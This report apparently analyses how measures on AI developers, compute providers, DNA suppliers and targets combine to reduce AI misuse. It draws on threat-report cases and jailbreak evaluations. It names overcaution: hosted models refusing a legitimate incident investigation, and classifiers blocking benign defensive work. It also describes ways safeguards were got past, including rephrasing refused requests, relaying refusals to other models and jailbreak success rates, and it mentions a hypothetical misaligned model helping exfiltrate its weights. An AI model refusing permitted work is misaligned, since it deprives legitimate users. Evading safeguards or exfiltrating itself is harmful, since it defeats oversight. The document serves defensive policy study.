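# Combining measures on AI developers, compute providers and other firms to reduce misuse

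## What misuse is and which firms can interrupt it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI systems to write fraudulent messages, make sexual images of people without their consent, and break into computer networks. Weapons are the more serious concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

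No single firm controls everything needed to commit a crime with AI. The company that trained the model usually did not make the chips, often does not own the data centre, and has no dealings with the laboratory supplier a criminal might buy from or the hospital network they might attack. Governments and companies therefore combine measures on several kinds of firms into packages, each meant to counter a stated harm.

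### Intent as the dividing line

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledge that "harmful" is contested and keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, nobody intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The paper treats structural risks as a separate category. These arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, and no one party could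 have prevented them by behaving differently.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Vetting customers would not prevent the overloaded line. Ordinary testing helps a good deal with that problem, but much less against a person who keeps looking for the case the testers missed. The areas overlap, and the paper gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves). A set of measures against misuse covers only part of that case.

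### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell break misuse into three stages, which they call the misuse chain. Someone gains the capability to do harm, uses it and causes harm, and then faces a response. Each stage has its own kind of intervention. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter account of the work, illustrates all three with pornographic deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of a real person made without that person's consent.

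Capability interventions come before the image exists. The developer of an image generator can block sexual imagery and can decline to publish the model in a form that lets users remove the block. Harm mitigation starts once someone has made the image. Most of the damage comes from its spread, so a social media platform that recognises the image and stops people from sharing it prevents much of the harm. Harm response comes afterwards. The offender loses access to the system and may face prosecution, the victim gets some remedy, and others have a reason not to try.

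Early interventions tend to block legitimate uses too. A language model that refuses to write anything about violence also refuses novelists and literary critics. Later on, a platform can see the image a user posts, and a court knows what the offender did with it, so both can act on facts the developer never had. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer later interventions where these are enough, and reserve restrictions on capabilities mainly for grave harms that later interventions cannot contain.

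Some measures taken early in the chain take effect late in it. For example, a developer can hide a watermark in every image that its model produces. The watermark helps platforms recognise the image as AI-made, and a mark specific to each user's copy of the model can point investigators to a culprit, although watermarking doesn't prevent misuse by itself. It barely affects honest users. But it helps only if other firms look for the mark and the offender doesn't remove it, and fairly simple editing can remove it.

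### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer's options for dealing with misuse depend heavily on how people access its model. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers and answers requests that users send to it. The provider can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

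The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the power to apply monitoring, classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers) and bans to all use of the model, because these measures require control over access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has an effect after the model is downloaded, but users who hold the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

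Open weights also have benefits. A hospital or a security team can keep its data on its own machines, researchers can study the model's internals, and nobody else can change or retire a user's copy. A model can be both open-weight and hosted, because "open-weight" describes what the developer has published and "hosted" describes how a particular user gets access. A company that publishes a model's weights and also serves the model from its own computers keeps its controls over customers who use its servers, but has none over people who download the weights.

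### What each firm can see and stop

Chip sellers stand at the start of the supply chain. A seller knows who is buying and how many chips, and it can refuse the sale, but it has little view of what the buyer later computes. The case for control at this point rests on some physical facts about computing power, or compute, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, lay out:

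- Compute is detectable. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, and most such buildings are easy to find on satellite images.
- It is excludable. A chip can do only so much work at once, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, by contrast, at almost no cost.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and rate their speed, so a rule can set a threshold and an authority can check it.

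The supply of advanced AI chips is also concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Those shares can shift, but a regulator still has far fewer firms to deal with than if it tried to control data or ideas.

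The argument is stronger for training models than for using them. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, takes a very large number of chips. Running a single copy takes relatively few, and Sastry and colleagues think it extremely difficult to detect which computers are doing so. Some dangerous models need hardly any compute. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers in 2021 used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules on a 2015 MacBook. Within hours they had a list of more than 40,000, some of which the model predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. No plausible limit on chip sales would have prevented that experiment.

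Most people who need many chips rent them from a compute provider. The provider knows which account is renting chips, how many and for how long, and can cut the customer off. It does not automatically know whether the customer is training a language model or forecasting the weather. To find out, it would have to monitor its customers' work, which raises privacy objections.

The basic tool is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, familiar from banking, in which a firm verifies who a customer is, who controls it and whether its activity fits its stated purpose. Anderljung and Hazell note that many cloud firms and chip sellers probably run such checks already to comply with the US Entity List, which names organisations that American exporters may not freely supply. The same checks could cover other likely misusers, and model developers could apply them to their own users.

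A model developer that hosts its model is best placed to judge users' intent because it has their requests. It can refuse requests, restrict or ban users, and report misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. The number of accounts it missed is unknown.

Another firm often stands between the developer and the public, building an application on the model. That firm knows its users and can add filters that suit a narrow purpose. A tax assistant, for example, has no reason to write attack code. The developer may see only the application firm's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which intruders, whom the company links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, stole API keys from business software vendors.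 These keys are the credentials a program uses to identify itself to a hosted model. The intruders used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations, including a French retail chain. A KYC check on the key's rightful owner would presumably have found nothing wrong.

Suppliers of physical inputs see an order and a customer. They may not know that AI played any part, but they don't need to, because a dangerous order is dangerous either way. For AI-designed toxins, Anderljung and Hazell think that measures outside AI, such as requiring chemical synthesis companies to screen orders and cooperate with police, probably matter more than limits on the model. Companies that make synthetic DNA are in a similar position for biological weapons.

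The owners of likely targets, such as banks, hospitals and software companies, see the attack whichever model helped to produce it. They can repair flaws in advance, require a login, detect intruders and shut them out. These defences work even when every firm upstream has failed to stop the misuse. They work much better for computer networks than for pathogens or poisons, where the target is the public and no owner can fix its weaknesses.

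### Defence in depth

Each of these barriers lets some misuse through. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several imperfect barriers so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, illustrate this with slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. The first slice is training the model to avoid harmful behaviour, followed by filters in the finished product, monitoring of use after release, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm. They report that, by developers' own figures for models up to July 2025, skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past models' safeguards about half the time.

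The gain from adding barriers depends on whether they fail on the same attempts. Suppose that each of two barriers lets through one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, the pair lets through one in a hundred. If the same stolen identity gets past both, the second barrier adds no protection against the thief who holds it. The model developer supplies most of the first three barriers, so even a system with many barriers can depend largely on one firm's control of one model.

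### One request, two models

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. AI agents had carried out the attack and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team wanted a model to read the log, reconstruct the attack and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code to the model.

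The team first tried hosted frontier models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally take.

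The team was defending itself, so its request was not misuse. The intrusion was not a plain case of misuse either, because OpenAI has said that a combination of its own models, one of them unreleased, drove it. But a criminal with a similar request can take the same route. The hosted model's developer refuses the request and may close the account, but the criminal can then run GLM-5.2 on rented or owned machines. Z.ai never receives the request, so it cannot refuse it. A compute provider sees only a customer with a modest order if the machines are rented, and nothing if the criminal owns them. The criminal also loses little capability by switching, since AISI found GLM-5.2 about level on hacking tasks with the best hosted models of four to seven months earlier.

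A real attacker met similar refusals and switched to another model without needing to download anything. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced a hacking campaign whose operator had tried several models. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests, and the company disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign. The operator instead ran the autonomous attacks on DeepSeek's model, through DeepSeek's own servers. Unit 42 thinks the Western providers' controls probably led the operator to do this. Those attacks failed because the targets' login requirements and other settings blocked them. The operator also attacked by hand, through other flaws, and took data from three organisations.

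## Choosing the harm and tracing the steps that lead to it

Anyone designing a package of measures first has to state what harm it must prevent, who would cause it and on what scale, because whether defences worked depends on the harm in question. In the hacking campaign that Unit 42 traced, the targets' login requirements prevented an autonomous attack by an AI agent but did not prevent the theft of data from three organisations.

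### Harm, attacker and scale

The policy research organisation RAND made these choices openly in an August 2026 report on AI-aided biological attacks. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND considered only events about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrated on stopping a release rather than coping with one. It sorted attackers into six profiles, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life-science research is close to that of the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but it mostly won't stop a state programme, so the analysts rely on deterrence for states. Groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

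A package "against bioweapons" is therefore underspecified. Refusing suspicious DNA orders could be decisive against an amateur and nearly irrelevant against a government.

Some AI developers specify the attacker's skill level in their danger thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose biological and chemical threshold is met when a model would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Its cyber threshold is met when a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, could use the model to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. In both cases the model must provide "material uplift", meaning help beyond what public research and tools already give. The developer does not define how much uplift is material, so two people could agree on the harm and the attacker and still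 disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold.

Two cases are specific enough to design measures against. In one, a small group with no state backing and little laboratory training wants to make a pathogen that could start a pandemic. In the other, a criminal group breaks into companies' networks, steals data and demands money.

### Why "AI misuse" is too broad a target

The most detailed public account of actual misuse is Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026, which also described the theft of API keys by the ShinyHunters group. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology that could be used for weapons, work on conventional arms, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The actors used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one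 distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

In one case of fraud, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk with at least 25,000 people. Paid workers handled the video calls that Claude could not, and other developers' models made the profile pictures and suggested replies. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, so no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to the other AI developers and to Apple and Google, whose app-store reviewers the studio had deceived by hiding features during review.

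In May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research, planned at a military research institute, would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer service. When Claude refused to answer a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI developers and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

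In a third case, a consultant to Mali's national security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country.

These cases have little in common beyond the model. App stores and payment firms could have shut down the dating apps, but they have no part in virus research, where research funders, laboratories and DNA suppliers matter more. In Mali, the mobile operators were well placed to notice the interception system, but they would have had to defy the state that wanted it. A measure can work very well against one of these harms and do nothing about the other two, so an estimate of how much a package reduces "AI misuse" in general is of little use.

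The report has limits as evidence. It covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected on its own models. The company chose the cases for being notable and new, and says that they "aren't typical misuse", so their number doesn't show how common each harm is. It does not assert that the scientists in the biological cases intended harm, so some of those cases may not be misuse in the sense used here. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, which gave it a commercial interest in looking vigilant. Even so, the report includes failures that a purely promotional document would have left out. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user rephrased it, producing guidance that named ten private citizens for police control.

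The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse are a broader but less detailed sample. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. The share may be different among hackers Anthropic didn't catch.

The September cases changed Anthropic's rules. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combines scattered bans on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section on deceptive campaigns, which has been in force since 12 November.

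### Two routes to harm

Once the harm and the attacker are fixed, a designer can list the steps between them and look for the firms that stand at each one. For the small group seeking a biological weapon, the steps are roughly these:

| Step | Firm that could notice | Firm that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a pathogen and learn what making it involves | Developer of a hosted model, if the group uses one | The same developer, by refusing requests or closing the account |
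| 2. Plan or adapt the design on a computer | Host of the biological design software; a compute provider sees only that someone is renting machines | Either, by ending access, if it learns the purpose |
| 3. Obtain genetic material | DNA supplier | DNA supplier, by refusing the order |
| 4. Obtain equipment, supplies and a place to work | Equipment sellers, contract laboratories | The same firms, by refusing the sale or the work |
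| 5. Produce the pathogen and correct mistakes | Developer of a hosted model, if the group asks for help; a contract laboratory, if it does the work | The same firms, by withdrawing help and alerting the police |
| 6. Release it | Hospitals and testing laboratories, once people fall ill | None; health authorities can only limit the spread |

The first row, and much of the second and fifth, don't apply to a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The group still needs genetic material and somewhere to work. Synthesis screening, in which the DNA supplier checks the customer and the sequence, therefore applies whichever model the group used, if the group orders from a supplier that screens.

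The criminal group's route involves more firms, and the victim comes into it much earlier:

| Step | Firm that could notice | Firm that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get access to a capable model | Model developer; the owner of a stolen key | Either, by cancelling the key or closing the account |
| 2. Search for targets and weaknesses | Model developer; sites that host code and apps; the target | Model developer, by refusing; software makers and targets, by fixing flaws and removing exposed passwords |
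| 3. Prepare tools and rent servers | Model developer; compute provider | Either, by ending service |
| 4. Break in | The target; its login provider | The target, by requiring a further proof of identity |
| 5. Move through the network and copy data | The target; its cloud host and security company | The same firms, by isolating machines and cancelling credentials |
| 6. Demand payment or sell the data | The target; messaging platforms; payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges | Platforms and payment firms, by closing accounts and freezing funds |

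The ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report followed much of this route. One of them used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that programmers had left inside. The keys went to a group on the messaging service Telegram. Amazon, the app stores and Telegram each held part of the evidence, but no part might have looked like theft on its own. RAND's analysts make a similar point about biology, where pooling warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies could reveal patterns that none of them can recognize alone.

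A firm that could stop a step may also act too slowly to do so. In one of these break-ins, the intruders went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A security team that read its alerts the next morning would have missed all of step 5. Another affiliate breached a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. Those customers could have done little at steps 4 and 5, because the break-in happened on the provider's network.

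### How much AI helps at each step

Restricting a model reduces misuse only to the extent that the model was helping the attacker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the advantage a model gives a determined user beyond what the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available provide. Few experiments measure this uplift. Developers use different tasks and criteria, and many of their studies have small samples or no control group.

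In biology, help from AI models is clearest on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

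Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet, though the AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

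The participants' notebooks suggest that chatbots could lower the barrier of hands-on skill, although many readers took the trial as evidence that they could not. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments on a computer and then join them at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

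This doesn't prove that a novice could complete the whole workflow with a 2026 model's help, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more able. But the 2025 result now offers little reassurance. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a package of measures that relies on the group's lack of skill at step 5 has one fewer barrier than intended.

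The evidence on network attacks includes more real cases and fewer controlled comparisons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords), but that its role in the growth of data theft appeared limited. In February 2026 they knew of no reported attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. The September cases have made that assessment largely out of date. Some of the operations Anthropic describes ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, although people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results.

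*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes two ways AI can help attackers. Volume uplift is the number of attempted attacks with AI divided by the number without it, where each number is the count of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. If AI lets each group make three times as many attempts and doubles the number of groups able to try, attempted attacks rise sixfold. Target uplift means that attackers who used to pick small victims can go after larger and better-defended ones.

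Anthropic's cases are stronger evidence of volume uplift. None depended on a wholly new technique, but the cost of labour fell. One French-speaking activist, using stolen keys, tracked 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic believes that such a campaign would until recently have needed a skilled team. It may well be right, but it has no comparison group to show what the same person would have managed without Claude.

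### The misuse-use trade-off

Almost every restriction on a model also costs its honest users something. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use trade-off and break it into ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use. The targetedness ratio compares how hard a measure hits misuse with how hard it hits use. Written out, their equation is:

*value ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

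*targetedness ratio* = (share of misuses flagged ÷ share of uses flagged) × (average effect on a flagged misuse ÷ average effect on a flagged use)

If the product of the two is above 1, the measure prevents harm that outweighs the value it destroys, not counting the cost of running it.

Suppose there is one misuse for every million honest uses, and a misuse does 100,000 times as much harm as an honest use does good. Total harm is then a tenth of total benefit (a value ratio of 0.1), so the model is well worth having. Suppose also that a filter flags 80% of misuses and 2% of honest uses, that blocked honest users lose the full benefit, and that half the blocked misusers find another way. The targetedness ratio is 40 × 0.5, or 20. Multiplying it by the value ratio gives 2, which is above 1, so the filter is worth having. If the filter flags 20% of honest uses instead, the product falls to 0.2.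 If it still flags only 2% but nine in ten blocked misusers switch to an open-weight model that serves them equally well, the product is 0.4, so even an accurate filter can fail this test purely because of what other firms offer.

Nobody has real values for most of these terms, especially the average harm of a rare catastrophe. Anderljung and Hazell therefore also give three conditions, some or all of which should hold before anyone restricts a capability: the harm from misuse is especially large, measures at later stages are not enough on their own, and the restriction can be targeted.

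The biological example meets the first two conditions. The harm from a pandemic would be enormous, and there is no equivalent of a software patch once a pathogen has been released. Anderljung and Hazell draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that states try to limit who has them at all.

Targeting is harder when the same knowledge has good and bad uses. The filters in Anthropic's report worked where the danger was well defined. A researcher planning work on bird flu in mammals got past the regional block but could use only weak, older models, which Anthropic judges gave mainly clerical help. Another user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although that knowledge could also help someone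 strengthen it. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably separate good from bad purposes in such work, and that it should give the strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. A narrow block on the most dangerous material, with vetting for access to the rest, looks justified against a small group without credentials, but it would do much less against a state institute whose scientists have real ones.

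The case for restricting capabilities is weaker for the criminal group. Most data thefts are serious, but victims can recover from them, and potential victims can do much to protect themselves. The restrictions are also poorly targeted and can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face's security team found when hosted models refused to help with its investigation.

Two developments weaken the case for relying on targets to protect themselves. The first is faster attacks, such as the three-hour takeover. The second is automated evasion. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild it until they did not. If criminals adopt that method, detection at steps 4 and 5 will give defenders less time than it used to. A sensible package for this harm would still rely mainly on measures by the targets and on closing abusive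 accounts. It would restrict only the capabilities that let attackers move faster than targets can make repairs, such as rapidly finding new flaws in widely used software.

### The objection from common harms

Critics can fairly say that focusing on catastrophes that have not happened, such as an AI-aided pandemic, takes money and attention from people already harmed by fraud, sexual deepfakes and surveillance. This neglect can also perpetuate itself, because harms are easy to rank low when they are poorly measured. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-generated scams and intimate images remain limited. Their 2026 report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped topics such as bias and privacy that the 2025 edition had covered.

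Their defence is that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, cover the broader effects. A better reply for someone designing a package is that building one around a pandemic does not imply that fraud matters less. Fraud needs a different package, built around app stores, banks and payment firms. Its designers can learn from failures and adjust, while those trying to prevent a pandemic may not get a second attempt.

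That reply holds only if governments are willing to build the second package too. If a government funds only the first, the critics' objection stands. Some measures would serve both packages, however. The dating-app studio and the virologists' platform both reached Claude through resellers that hid who the real customer was, and the ShinyHunters affiliates hid their identity by using stolen keys, so closing those routes would hinder all three.

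## Choosing measures for model developers

People can get around a developer's customer identity checks by using resellers or stolen API keys. The developer can also test the model, limit what the model learns, train it to refuse harmful requests, filter traffic, monitor accounts, secure the weights and decide whether to publish them.

Many developers have written down which of these measures they will use and when. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards on deployment, and eleven include protection for the model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities call for stronger protection, and nine state when the company would hold back a release. Only seven commit the company to tests that try to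 draw out everything the model can do. This is a problem because a safeguard tied to a threshold will not start if the tests miss the ability. These counts date from December 2025 and may change as companies revise their frameworks. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards, so testers often switch them off. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes such a test on OpenAI's strongest models. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no planted way in.

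Testing does not stop attackers by itself, but developers can use it to decide which other measures a model needs. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, a model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for hacking. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

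Testing affects honest users mainly by making them wait, as they did when OpenAI delayed Astra. The developer also needs outside testers and has to trust them with sensitive material. When AISI examined OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI supplied model versions with certain guardrails removed, prototypes of the safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. Even thorough tests can give misleading results. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that evaluations before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the real world.

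### Limiting what the model learns

Users can't persuade a model to help with something dangerous if it never learned how. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to erase particular knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Filtering seems to hold up better, even in open-weight models, and works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But training datasets are so large that no developer can be sure it has removed all the dangerous material.

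The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, points out two more problems with filtering. A model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material, and a user who already has the missing knowledge can put it in the prompt or train the model on it. Filtering therefore works best against a small group that wants a pathogen but doesn't know what knowledge it lacks, and less well against a state institute, which can supply that knowledge from its own documents.

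How much filtering harms honest users depends on how narrow the filter is. Data on pathogens also helps people design vaccines, so a broad filter would make the model worse at medicine. The problem is harder in computer security, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether someone plans to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training, according to a blog post on the model's release, but it also shipped the model with automated safeguards and a vetting programme, presumably because it did not think the reduction was enough. Filtering also depends on restraint from other developers. If a rival publishes an equally capable model trained on the unfiltered data, the group can download that one.

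### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of good refusals, or by rewarding the answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. This deters casual misusers and people with little skill. It need not make the model much less useful to honest users. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones. But refusal training leaves the harmful ability in the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo the refusals, so a developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model has to check what they train it on.

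Classifiers add a second check from outside the model. In a post on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sets out four categories that its cyber classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
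| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The mistaken blocks come from what Anthropic calls the safety margin. A classifier cannot detect a user's purpose, so the company sets it to block some safe requests too, allowing only those that look very clearly harmless. A wider margin blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than it gave its earlier models.

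Blocking legitimate requests mostly harms defenders. Hugging Face's request to analyse an intruder's log seems to belong in the bottom row, yet the hosted models refused much of the work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. A developer can pass a question to a weaker model instead of refusing outright. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 on some topics.

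The line between the two middle rows depends partly on what other companies' models can do. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find belongs in the high-risk category. Once several public models can find it, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix it too. Anthropic therefore has to track the abilities of its rivals' models as well as its own.

### How well these safeguards hold

Skilled attackers can still jailbreak models, meaning get past their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested, but that the effort required had risen sharply. For some kinds of harmful request, jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many harmful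 requests, rose from minutes to several hours.

Tests of newer models have given mixed results. In 2026 the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that outsiders Anthropic paid to look for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 found none in more than 1,000 hours. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its report on the model's safety testing, says the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks.

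The developers chose the terms of those last two tests, which makes the results hard to compare. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four frontier models under identical conditions in July 2026 and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but defeating those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. An attacker with access to all four can choose the cheapest to misuse, so strong safeguards on two models do little to protect the public while two similarly capable models with weak safeguards remain available. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developers already use, which suggests that developers with weaker safeguards could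 close much of the gap without new research.

Progress across the industry has been slower than the best cases imply. Bengio and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded about half the time within ten attempts, a rate that had been falling only slightly. They also cite a study in which members of the public submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 edition of the report found that safeguards were improving but people could still circumvent them, and that open-weight models were especially susceptible.

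The number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of harm, because some produce only a single useless answer. After Fable 5's launch, a dispute over one bypass preceded a US government ban that took the model offline for a time. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* quotes a statement that the flaws the bypass exposed were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that would help settle such disputes. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below.

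The first of those scores can override the rest. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it, that jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This seems the right way to count, but it means that a good developer's safeguards can contribute less to a package of measures even if nobody breaks them, because they prevent less harm each time a rival publishes a stronger model with weak safeguards.

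### Monitoring accounts and banning users

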